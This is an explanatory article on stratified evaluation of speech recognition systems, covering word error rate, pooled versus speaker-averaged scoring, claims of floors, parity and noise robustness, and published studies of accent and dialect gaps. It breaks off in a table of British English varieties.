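# Testing whether speech recognition works for everyone: evaluation by accent, background noise and speech impairment

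## How speech recognition is scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Developers usually rank ASR systems by a single overall error figure, which they calculate by comparing the output with a human transcript of the same audio. A system can score well overall and still fail people with certain accents, people in noisy places or people with impaired speech. Stratified evaluation checks for this by including enough data from each group of speakers and each recording condition to support a separate result.

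How much an ASR error matters depends largely on who can catch it. A deaf person watching a captioned video can't check the captions against the sound. A doctor can correct a medical note if they reread it while the conversation is still fresh. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found such mistakes in notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record of it. England's health service uses 27 of these tools, none of them regulated as a medical device. On phone lines, the transcript often goes straight to another program, which may act on the words without anyone checking them. *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), Microsoft's December 3 announcement of a transcription model, lists contact centres and voice agents among the products that build on the transcript. ASR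 also helps people who have difficulty typing, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). For someone who controls the lights and the front door by voice, a recognition error can mean that the door doesn't open.

### Word error rate

The usual score is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the software's output with the reference transcript, the human-made text that counts as correct, and counts the differences. A difference is a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). With S, D and I for the number of each, and N for the number of words in the reference:

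WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "call my sister at nine tonight" and the software writes "call sister at about five tonight".

| Reference | call | my | sister | at | – | nine | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | call | – | sister | at | about | five | tonight |
| Error | | D | | | I | S | |

There is one error of each type and the reference has six words, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%.

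Scoring programs search for the alignment of the two sentences that needs the fewest edits, a number computer scientists call the minimum edit distance. Comparing the sentences position by position would have matched only "call" and "tonight", giving four errors instead of three. Different alignments can tie for the fewest edits, as *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes. Here the program could also have paired "nine" with "about" and treated "five" as the extra word, and the total would still be three. Before counting, testers usually also remove unimportant differences, such as between "I'm" and "I am" or between British and American spelling, a step called normalisation.

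The formula gives every word the same weight. In the example, dropping "my" raises the WER as much as changing "nine" to "five", though only the second error would make the call four hours early. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports two real errors from recordings of accented English that gave the same WER, one turning "go meet" into "go to meet" and the other turning "plastic snake" into "plastic snack". Jurafsky and Martin say researchers mostly agree that it would be better to weight important words more heavily, but haven't settled on a measure that suits every use. Other measures exist, but Cheng and colleagues found that 86.6% of 305 ASR papers from Interspeech, a speech-technology conference, for 2023 to 2025 used WER, and 180 of the papers used no other measure.

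WER can exceed 100%, so it is not quite the percentage of words that went wrong. This is because insertions count as errors but don't add to the number of reference words, which the errors are divided by. If a person says "lights off" and the software writes "like it's all for", there are two substitutions and two insertions against two reference words, and the WER is 200%. WER can also exceed 100% on longer stretches when the software produces text for sound that contains no words from the speaker. There is an old example in the sample reports for sclite, a free scoring program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Debian (2015), a Linux distribution, publishes along with the source code. In one segment the reference is empty and the recogniser wrote 17 words, ending in "the job market". That segment has no WER of its own, because calculating it would mean dividing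 by zero, but its 17 errors still count towards the speaker's total.

Companies often quote accuracy instead of WER, but the word has two meanings. It can mean 100% minus WER, or the share of reference words that the software got right, which leaves out insertions. Another of the sclite samples has 1,406 reference words, with 131 substitutions, 12 deletions and 26 insertions. Its WER is 12.0%, so its accuracy is 88.0% in the first sense and 89.8% in the second. The difference is much larger in the "lights off" case, where accuracy is minus 100% in the first sense and 0% in the second.

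### Pooled and speaker-averaged WER

A test has many speakers, and there is more than one way to get from their errors to one number. Pooled WER divides all the errors in the test by all the reference words. Speaker-averaged WER works out a rate for each speaker first and then takes the mean. Take two speakers, one of whom talks a lot and is easy to recognise:

| | Reference words | Errors | WER |
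|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Speaker B | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |
| Speaker-averaged | | | 22.5% |

Pooled WER estimates how many corrections a set of recordings will need per hundred words, which is what a transcription office would want to know. Speaker-averaged WER is the error rate to expect for a speaker picked at random from the test, and it is usually more relevant to judging whether a system serves its users. Even so, the average of 22.5% matches neither A's error rate nor B's.

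The two figures differ whenever the amount people say is related to how well the system recognises them. Exactly,

pooled WER = speaker-averaged WER + cov(N, WER) / mean(N)

where N is now each speaker's word count and cov is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. In the table the covariance is negative, because the person with the high error rate said little, and it takes 14 points off the average. If everybody supplies the same number of words the covariance is zero and the choice stops mattering.

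Sample reports from the scoring program sclite show that pooled and speaker-averaged word error rates (WER) can be close or several percentage points apart. In one report, three speakers contributed 458, 544 and 404 words, and the pooled WER is 12.0% and the speaker average 12.3%. In another, four speakers contributed between 188 and 704 words. The speaker with the fewest words had a WER of 89.4%, while the other three had between 43.6% and 51.6%. The pooled WER there is 52.7% and the speaker average is 58.9%. The program prints both figures, so a tester who has labelled the speakers doesn't have to calculate the average separately.

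A published score may use either method. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025), a test on people holding separate conversations at once, uses the average over speakers as its final score. A third method averages over utterances, which are single recorded sentences or turns. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) uses "micro" for the pooled figure and "macro" for the average over utterances. Averaging over utterances gives short ones as much weight as long ones. If the software mishears someone's "yes" but gets their next sentence of thirty words entirely right, the pooled WER is 1/31, about 3%, and the utterance average is 50%. A report's "macro-averaged WER" may be an average over utterances, speakers or whole datasets, so it is worth checking which.

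### Task success

People who talk to a voice assistant usually don't see a transcript. They want it to do something, such as set an alarm, so a suitable measure is task success, the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the user asked. If it carries out 83 out of 100 requests correctly, task success is 83%.

Task success and word error rate (WER) can rank the same results differently. If an assistant hears "turn on the kitchen light" as "turn on kitchen light", it makes one error in five words, a WER of 20%, but the light still comes on. If it hears "set an alarm for seven fifteen" as "set an alarm for seven fifty", it makes one error in six words, a WER of about 17%, but the alarm rings 35 minutes late. WER also misses some failures. If the assistant doesn't respond to its wake word, there is no transcript to score, but the attempt still counts as a task failure. An assistant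 may also transcribe a request perfectly and then play the wrong song.

A low WER also does not mean that most sentences are transcribed without a mistake. In the sclite report with a WER of 12.0%, 38 of the 51 sentences contained at least one error, so about three-quarters of them would not have been good enough for a task that needs every word to be right. These were business news sentences of about 28 words each, and a larger share of short commands would be error-free.

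### Accent, noise and speech impairment

A stratum (plural strata) is a group of speakers or a recording condition that the tester chooses before the test and reports results for separately. Claims that a system is inclusive or robust are mostly about strata defined by accent, background noise or speech impairment.

Accent covers only pronunciation, while dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary. Northern Arizona University's online lesson *Language vs Dialect* contrasts "He done did it" with "He did it", a difference in grammar and therefore in dialect. Indiana University defines an accent as the pronunciation that goes with a dialect, and by that definition everyone has one, including newsreaders. Accent and dialect cause different scoring errors. An unfamiliar vowel may lead the software to the wrong word, while unfamiliar grammar may lead it to "correct" the speaker. If "he done did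 it" is transcribed as "he did it", the missing word counts as a deletion and the WER is 25%, however clear the pronunciation was. Jurafsky and Martin give the general rule that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the variety the system was trained on.

Noise is a property of the recording, not the speaker, so the same person can appear in both the quiet and noisy groups. Testers measure it by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is how much stronger the speech is than the background, in decibels. A lower SNR means a noisier recording. The microphone also affects difficulty. A headset in a quiet room produces audio that is much easier to recognize than audio from a distant microphone on a city street.

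Speech impairment covers several conditions that affect speech recognition software in very different ways. Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by brain or nerve damage that impairs control of the speech muscles. *Dysarthria*, a patient guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, lists cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS among its causes. Stuttering interrupts speech with repeated sounds or words, drawn-out sounds and silent blocks, although the speaker knows exactly what they want to say. NIDCD, the US institute for research on communication disorders, estimates that roughly 3 million Americans stutter. Aphasia is a disorder of language itself, caused by brain damage, that affects finding words and forming sentences. In an example from NIDCD, a person with aphasia may say "Walk dog" for "I will take the dog for a walk".

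ASHA's guide advises people with dysarthria to rest before and after talking a lot. A test that lets people talk for as long as they like will therefore probably collect fewer words from them, and pooled WER will then give these speakers less weight.

Published error rates give a rough idea of how much such differences can matter. Jurafsky and Martin collected figures for strong systems from about 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on the easier half of a set of English audiobooks, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. These figures don't isolate the effect of dialect or noise, because speech read aloud is easier to recognise than conversation anyway. To isolate one factor, a tester has to keep the others constant.

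### Accurate on average and accurate for each group

Calling a speech recognition system accurate can mean that its overall error rate is low, or that its error rate is low for every group that will use it. People often confuse the two. For example, the title of Microsoft's announcement ranks its model first "on multilingual accuracy", which reads as a claim about an overall figure. That claim may well be true, but by itself it doesn't show how well the model works for a caller with a strong Glasgow accent or for someone with Parkinson's disease.

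An overall figure also depends on whose speech is in the test. The 1.4% above comes from the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. Its makers ran an earlier recogniser on every speaker and put roughly the half with the lowest error rates into "clean", where accents are closer to US English.

If WER is below 10% for every group, the average is below 10% too, but an average below 10% can include groups with a higher WER. Similarly, the average can improve while one group's WER gets worse. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch recogniser on recordings of adult native speakers, then trained it again with altered copies of the recordings, some sped up or slowed down, to help it handle more varied speech. They tested both versions on read speech from native children, native teenagers, older adults,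 non-native teenagers and non-native adults. Averaged over the five groups, WER fell from 40.0% to 37.2%. For non-native adults, who already had the highest WER, it rose from 57.2% to 57.5%.

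## Why an overall error rate cannot support an inclusivity claim

Pooled WER is a weighted average of the error rates of the groups in the test. Each group's weight is its share of the reference words. If group 1 supplies a share w₁ of the words, group 2 a share w₂ and so on, then

overall WER = w₁ × WER₁ + w₂ × WER₂ + …

This is because each group's errors equal its WER times its word count.

Suppose testers compare two systems on recordings from three groups of speakers, who supply 90%, 8% and 2% of the words:

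| | Share of words | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 90% | 5% | 6% |
| Middle group | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Smallest group | 2% | 40% | 25% |
| Overall WER | | 6.5% | 6.86% |
| WER with equal weights | | 20% | 14.3% |

System A has a lower overall WER than system B but a higher WER for both smaller groups. Its one-point lead in the largest group lowers its overall WER by 0.9 points relative to B. Its 15-point deficit in the smallest group adds back only 0.3 points, and its deficit in the middle group adds 0.24. The ranking depends on the mix of speakers. If the middle group still supplied 8% of the words and the smallest group supplied more than 4.25%, B would have the lower overall WER with no change to either system.

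The overall WER limits how badly a system can do for a group, but the limit is very loose for a small group. A group's WER can't be higher than the overall WER divided by the group's share of the words. If the overall WER is 6.5%, a group with 8% of the words could have a WER as high as 81%, and a group with 2% could have one as high as 325%, since WER can exceed 100%.

Something close to this example has happened with Whisper, OpenAI's family of open speech recognisers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested two sizes of it on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The larger model, large-v3, had a lower overall WER than the medium one (10.96% against 12.59%) and did better on American, Canadian, English and Australian accents. It did worse on African accents (13.0% against 11.5%) and much worse on Indian accents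 (19.0% against 13.2%). Only 511 of the roughly 16,400 recordings were of Indian-accented speech, so if those recordings are of typical length, a rise of almost six points there adds only about 0.2 points to the overall figure.

Most of the extra errors were hallucinations, text that corresponds to nothing the speaker said. On Indian-accented speech, large-v3 substituted wrong words less often than the medium model did, but it inserted about six times as many extra words. In one case it replaced a sentence about an unpopular officer with "the 1st day of", repeated over and over. A company with mostly Indian callers would have picked the worse system for them if it had chosen by overall WER.

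### Where the weights come from

The weights in an overall error rate reflect the makeup of the test set, whose speakers can differ a lot from the people who will use the system. VoxPopuli, a common test collection of European Parliament speech, has about 1,800 transcribed hours, of which 29 are accented English. If a system failed on all 29, its average error rate over the whole collection would barely change.

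Rankings often average over datasets instead of words. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking on the AI platform Hugging Face that covers 86 systems and 12 datasets. Its headline score gives each public dataset the same weight, so a speaker's influence on the score depends on how many other people are in their dataset. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced a set of private recordings with separate averages for American and non-American accents. The non-American average combines Australian, Canadian, Indian and British speech. Hugging Face doesn't publish a score for each of these accents, so that developers can't tune their systems to one of them, but this also means readers can't tell whether a system does worse for Indian speakers than for British ones.

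Giving every accent the same weight makes small groups count, and in the example above it puts B ahead, but one group can still dominate the average. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded role-played customer calls in 14 English accents, with 10 to 16 speakers each. With one automatic method of segmenting the recordings, Whisper's equally weighted average WER fell from 16.0% for large-v2 to 15.0% for large-v3. However, WER rose for seven of the 14 accents, including British, Mexican, Singaporean and South African. The improvement came from Indian English, where WER fell from 33.0% to 11.9%. Without that accent, the average would have risen from 14.7% to 15.3%.

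Large-v3 therefore looks bad for Indian speakers in one test and much improved in the other. The tests compared it with different earlier models, and one used speech read aloud while the other used conversational speech. A result for an accent may not carry over to other systems or kinds of speech.

Averages over datasets have the same weakness. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared every pair of the top 20 systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard as of October 2025, using the eight datasets then on it. For each pair, Oh checked whether the system with the better average also won on more than 60% of the datasets, whether its lead was more than trivial relative to the variation between datasets, and whether it would keep its lead if one dataset were dropped. In 45.8% of the pairs, the winner failed at least one check. In about a third, dropping a single dataset reversed the order. Oh compared results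 across datasets rather than groups of speakers, but they show how easily the choice of test material can decide a ranking.

### Sixteen systems, 2021 to 2025

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the problem solves itself, as a developer might expect, as each generation of systems improves on the last. It orders 16 well-known systems by release date. Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google released them between 2021 and 2025.

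Metzger and colleagues first looked at what the developers themselves had tested. The technical reports for these systems contain 61 evaluations, each on one test collection. Only 12 used a collection that took accent diversity into account, while mainstream US English was always included. Some reports, such as those for Microsoft's WavLM and Meta's Omnilingual, had no accent test at all. Metzger and colleagues argue that developers use standard tests partly to make sure that a new system hasn't become worse at something the old one did well. If the tests rarely include minority accents, developers get no warning when a new system recognizes those accents less accurately.

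The researchers then ran all 16 systems on speech that none of the developers had used for evaluation. They chose four of 39 candidate collections and divided them into eight datasets. The recordings include set passages read by second-language speakers, a smaller amount of unscripted speech, and speech by people from different parts of Britain and Ireland. In each dataset, they picked the accent with the highest average WER across the 16 systems and subtracted the WER for a standard accent from the WER for that accent. The standard was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the other.

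The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and US English in readings from *The Little Prince*. To see whether the gaps were shrinking, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between release order and gap size. A value of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. They found a statistically significant decline in only two of the eight datasets, the British and Irish set (−0.75) and L2-Arctic (−0.60), which contains sentences read by second-language speakers.

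The study also measured setbacks, averaging the increase in WER for each accent over every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. The minority accent had the larger average setback in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. In one set of short sentences, the average setback was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for US speakers. The largest single setback, 65 points, also affected Nkore speakers, and was between OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 and Meta's MMS. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, not to beat Whisper on English, so this result is weak evidence about the general trend, but it does show that a newer system is not always a safe replacement.

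Some features of the study make the gaps look larger or less certain than they may be:

- The researchers chose the worst accent in each dataset, so 9 to 26 points is the range for the worst-served accents and not for minority accents in general. The worst of many small groups also looks worse than it really is, partly by chance.
- Several groups are very small. L2-Arctic has four speakers for each first language. For its unscripted part, which had no standard speaker, one of the researchers recorded the US English sample.
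- All the Irish speakers were men, while the southern British sample was half women, so accent isn't the only difference between those two groups.
- Setbacks in points tend to be larger where error rates are already high. If two accents at 5% and 30% both get a tenth worse, the first gains half a point of WER and the second gains three.

With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to count as statistically significant, so a modest decline in the gaps in the other six datasets could have gone undetected. The study gives good evidence that large gaps lasted through 2025, but weaker evidence that they weren't shrinking.

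### Will larger models close the gaps?

Some evidence supports this hope. The gap narrowed in two of the datasets that Metzger and colleagues used, and larger models usually recognize accented speech better than smaller models in the same family. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports that larger Whisper models had lower WER on second-language English under every training method it compared. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper Small had a WER of 55% on Nepali-accented English, and Whisper Large had a WER of about 38%.

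Some gaps between groups are also smaller in larger models. Ginjala and colleagues used Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which US speakers read the same prompts, so differences in wording can't explain differences in WER. Whisper Small had a WER of 18.6% for Black speakers and 10.5% for White speakers, a gap of 8.1 points. For large-v3, the figures were 10.2% and 9.4%, a gap of less than one point. On Common Voice, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR had a lower WER than the 0.6-billion one on Indian accents (7.8% against 11.1%) and African accents (8.0% against 9.6%), and a smaller gap between its best and worst accents.

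Other evidence suggests that the improvement isn't dependable. Making Whisper larger nearly closed the gap between Black and White speakers, but it also introduced the hallucinations on Indian-accented speech. The WER of IBM's Granite on African accents rose from 10.0% to 16.1% when the model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two declines in the longitudinal study also left gaps. In L2-Arctic, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish set, the gap widened with each of the last releases, and for the newest system it was back at the 9.2-point average for the whole period.

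Even after the improvement, the models had a WER of about 38% on Nepali-accented English, compared with 2–3% on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection. The test sets differ in other ways too, so accent does not explain the whole gap, but few people would find a transcript with a 38% error rate usable.

Gaps have also turned up in newer products. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tests two commercial systems that listen and reply in speech. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of comprehension questions spoken in a General American accent and 88.1% of those spoken in a Mandarin accent. The test used synthetic voices to keep the words and speaking style the same, though synthetic accents may not match those of real speakers.

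Training aimed at particular speakers may be more reliable than scaling up. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers for financial voice assistants on British accents. Further training narrowed the spread between the best- and worst-served accents from 2.3 to 1.5 points in one model and from 2.7 to 1.7 points in another. The second model's overall WER fell only from 16.6% to 16.5%, so comparing overall figures would have missed most of the training's effect.

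Even if larger models narrow gaps in most cases, a buyer can't infer from that trend whether the system they are considering is an exception.

### Claims that a test can refute

"Works for everyone" and "robust to accents and noise" are hard to test because they don't specify which people, what recordings or how many errors. Reporting results separately for different groups of people is a start. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) calls this disaggregated evaluation and points out that design choices affect what conclusions a tester can draw. Anyone making a claim needs to fix the most important of those choices in advance.

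There are three common kinds of claim. A floor claim says that no stratum has a WER above some limit. It sets a minimum quality, which means a maximum error rate. A parity claim says that no gap between strata is larger than some margin. A robustness claim says that WER rises by no more than some amount as the noise gets worse. The table gives an example of each, with invented limits:

| | Population | Conditions | Promise | Refuted by |
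|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Adults in the UK with mild dysarthria, and adults without a speech impairment | Dictating messages on their own phones in a quiet room | Speaker-averaged WER of at most 15% in each group | A WER clearly above 15% in either group |
| Parity | Adult callers with Scottish, Welsh, Indian or southern English accents | Real calls to a bank's phone line | No accent's WER is more than 3 points above any other's | A gap clearly larger than 3 points between any two accents |
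| Robustness | The same callers | Café noise added to the calls at SNRs of 20, 10 and 5 dB | In each accent, WER at 10 and 5 dB is at most 4 points higher than at 20 dB | A rise clearly larger than 4 points in any accent at either level |

Because every test uses a sample of speakers, it can only estimate a plausible range for a group's word error rate (WER). If a company claims that a group's WER is at most 15%, a range of 16% to 22% refutes the claim, 9% to 13% supports it, and 12% to 18% leaves it undecided. A company that treats undecided results as passes can "support" almost any claim by testing very few people.

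The claim should also name the system's version and settings. *Mind the Accent Gap* reports results for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B run in two ways. On whole recordings, its WER was 11.4% for Scottish speakers and 11.1% overall. On audio split into chunks, those figures rose to 22.2% and 15.2%, while WER rose by no more than 2.6 points for any other accent. A company that tested the model on whole recordings but used it on chunks could publish an accurate result that didn't apply to its Scottish customers.

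#### Floor claims

Individual users are likely to want to know whether the system will work well enough for people like them, and a floor claim addresses that question. The error limit should depend on what the system is used for, since searching old recordings for a topic can tolerate more errors than writing a medical note.

On the call-centre recordings of Beck and colleagues, the most accurate system tested, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had an average WER of 8.3% over 14 accents. It would be true to claim that its average on that test was under 10%, but not that every accent was, because WER was 10.3% for both Chinese and Indian English, 10.9% for Singaporean and 11.1% for Scottish. All 14 accents were below 12%, but with only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, 11.1% is too close to 12% to establish 12% as a floor that every accent meets.

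A stratum's WER is an average, so a floor claim can hide poor results inside a broadly defined group. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* reports that WER for Romanian and Italian speakers of English differed by nearly 20 points, so a single figure for "European accents" would describe neither group. Even a narrow group can contain a few people for whom the system hardly works. A company that wants to make a claim about individual speakers can instead promise, for example, that at least nine in ten speakers in every stratum have a WER below 15%.

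#### Parity claims

A parity claim, meaning a claim of equal treatment, needs a margin stated either in percentage points or as a ratio, because the two can lead to different conclusions. Word error rates of 1% and 3% for two groups differ by 2 points and have a ratio of 3, while rates of 20% and 30% differ by 10 points but have a ratio of 1.5.

Researchers use several formulas to measure the gap between groups. According to *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026), the most common one averages WER over the speakers in each group and expresses it as a percentage above or below the average for the whole test. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these percentages. Because the formula divides by the overall average, the gap changes with the mix of speakers in the test, even if each group's error rate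 stays the same. A gap in percentage points between two named groups doesn't have this problem.

Herron and colleagues call a system fair to a group if the difference is "statistically negligible". That standard is too easy to meet if it means only that the test found no significant difference. In their worked example, it takes about 35 speakers per group to detect a gap of 10 points reliably, so a study with ten speakers per group could easily miss one. If the largest acceptable gap is set in advance, the company has to show that the actual gap is smaller. This usually takes many more speakers than showing that a large gap exists.

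A system can also reach parity by being equally bad for everyone. Of the nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested, the older recogniser Wav2Vec2 had the smallest WER ratio between ethnic groups, at 1.58, but its lowest WER for any group was 26.3%. Parity and a floor, meaning a minimum accuracy for every group, can favour different systems. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had 8.5% and 2.8%. Whisper is closer to parity between these two groups, but Qwen has the better floor, and a Black user would make fewer corrections with it. A parity claim should therefore come with a floor claim.

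#### Robustness claims

A robustness claim describes a change, so it needs a starting point, an end point and a type of noise. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests music separately from noises such as traffic and crowd chatter. The starting error rate also matters, because a system whose error rate rises from 40% to 41% in heavy noise is robust in this sense but not useful.

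A robustness claim can also hold for the test as a whole and fail for a group. Ginjala and colleagues added recorded noise to their test speech. On Fair-Speech, the overall WER of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B rose only from 4.7% to 7.4% when the noise was as strong as the speech (0 dB SNR). On Common Voice, with noise 10 dB weaker than the speech, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%, for Canadian accents. A claim that noise raises WER by at most 3 points would have held for the Canadian speakers and failed for the Indian ones. This model had the most even results across accents in clean audio, so similar accuracy across accents in quiet conditions does not guarantee the same in noise.

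Testers need to check intermediate levels as well as extremes, because errors don't always rise steadily with difficulty. When the same researchers inserted silence equal to 25% of each recording's length, the WER of Whisper Small for African accents rose to 4.2 times its original level, and the ratio between its worst and best accents went from 3.2 to 15. With more silence, that ratio fell almost to its original value, so testing only with no silence and with the most silence would have missed the problem. Very severe conditions can also make gaps look smaller, because the system starts failing everyone.

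### What an overall figure is still good for

An overall WER is still the right measure of total correction work, as long as the test has the same mix of speakers and recordings as the job. It is also a reasonable way to narrow a long list of systems to a few worth testing in detail. Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models but objects only to treating them as proof of general superiority.

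An overall error rate can't support a floor claim, but it can refute one, because if the average is over the limit, at least one group is too. IBM's Granite 2B averaged a 13.3% error rate across the 14 call-centre accents, which is enough to reject a claim that it stays below 13% for every accent on those recordings.

Likewise, if an update raises the overall WER on the same recordings, it must have made recognition worse for at least one group.

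## Defining accent groups and choosing accented speech

Before testing whether a system works equally well for Scottish, Welsh, Indian and southern English callers, a tester has to decide which callers belong in each group. Researchers seldom explain how they do this. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, read 22 papers from 2022 on accent and speech technology, and none of them defined accent. Ten papers divided speakers by country or region, eight into native and non-native, four by first language and two by race. Some divided speakers in more than one way, and two gave no categories.

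The tester also has to choose what the speakers will say, and to find out whether the system met the same material in training.

### Ways to label an accent

The simplest method is to ask people what accent they have. They know about influences on their speech that no record shows, such as growing up in Leeds with Jamaican parents. But Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and accent choice*, found that Common Voice volunteers describe their accents in diverse ways, which someone then has to sort into groups. Labels can also be missing. In the Common Voice test recordings that Ginjala and colleagues used, only about 2,300 of roughly 16,400 fell into the six accent groups with at least 50 recordings. The rest presumably had no accent label or a rare one. The "African" group, which covered a whole continent, had 51 recordings.

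Having speakers choose from a fixed list avoids the sorting but forces them into its categories. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) lists the eight dialect labels in the Sonos dataset, a collection of voice-assistant requests from about 1,000 speakers. Six are regions of the US, and the other two are "Asian" and "Latino". As Herron and colleagues point out, "Asian" combines speakers from South and East Asia, so a single figure for the label may not be accurate for either group. The list also mixes region with ethnicity, so a Korean American who grew up in Georgia could fit two labels.

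Country of birth is easy to record and matches how companies think about their markets. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) uses it for more than 2,700 speakers, born in 171 countries and recorded in the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection. But people move, and people born in the same country can have different first languages. "Indian English", for example, covers speakers of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and many other languages.

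Grouping speakers by first language captures the sound habits they carry over into English. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on seven collections of English speech. One of them, NVIDIA's Canary-1B, had a WER of about 10% for speakers whose first language is tonal, meaning that pitch distinguishes one word from another, as in Mandarin or Vietnamese. Its WER was about 5.5% for speakers of languages that use stress instead, such as Spanish.

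A first-language label doesn't show how well someone speaks English. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine recent commercial and open systems and three of their own on Dutch. For most of these systems, language proficiency affected the gaps between groups more than demographic or sociolinguistic factors did. Testers who record first language should therefore also record proficiency, or at least the age at which each person started learning the language.

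First language is also a weak label for people whose first language is English. In Fair-Speech, Meta's dataset of US speakers, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for first-language English speakers and 3.8% for first-language Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this gap to ethnicity, because the first-language English speakers in the dataset are disproportionately Black or Native American. The first-language results alone could mislead a reader into thinking that learning English late improves recognition.

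Testers can also play clips to listeners and ask them how strong the accent is. These ratings are based on the speech instead of the speaker's biography, and they distinguish a mild Scottish accent from a strong one. But they also depend on the listener. Prinos and colleagues argue that people mainly notice an accent when they aren't used to hearing it, so a panel in Glasgow and a panel in Atlanta would probably rate the same clip differently.

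### Dialect density

Dialect density measures how much of a dialect a speaker uses. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) used it in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which researchers still cite although the systems it tested are long out of date. They ran speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on short clips from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching 2,141 clips from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every system's WER was nearly twice as high for Black speakers. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless, the transcripts were useless for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

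The researchers then took 50 clips from each of the three places where the Black speakers lived. They counted the features of African American Vernacular English in each clip, both sounds and grammar, and divided by the number of words:

| Place | Speakers | Dialect features per 100 words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina (Black speakers) | 21 | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC (Black speakers) | 39 | 8.8 | 31% |
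| Rochester, New York (Black speakers) | 13 | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California (white speakers) | 17 | not measured | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California (white speakers) | 25 | not measured | 15% |

The word error rate rose with the density of dialect features, and Black speakers in Rochester had about the same error rate as white speakers in Sacramento. Black men used more dialect features than Black women and had a higher average error rate, 41% against 30%. There were too few speakers per place to tell whether the differences between places would hold in general. The Black and white speakers also came from two separate interview projects in different parts of the country, so region and recording conditions may account for some of the racial gap.

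Dialect density has more than one formula. One divides the number of accent features a speaker used by the number of words spoken. In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues instead divided it by the number of times the speaker could have used a feature. Suppose that 8 of someone's 100 words contain a "th" that could become a "d" or a "t", and the speaker makes the change in 4 of them. Counting only that feature, the density is 4 per 100 words by the first formula and 50% by the second, so densities from different studies may not be comparable.

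Hung and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of accent from that of speaking speed, because fast speech is harder to recognise in any accent. Ten men, two from each of five British varieties, performed the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions, and the team ran the recordings through Google's speech-to-text service. Two phoneticians checked two of the answers for 61 accent features. The table gives each man's WER and, in brackets, the average length of his speech sounds in milliseconds. Longer sounds mean slower speech.

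| Variety | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire | 9% (72) | 10% (72) |
| Estuary English | 22% (67) | 12% (69) |
| Multicultural London English | 15% (64) | 31% (62) |
| General Northern English | 11% (71) | 18% (63) |
| Received Pronunciation | 16% (70) | 18% (68) |

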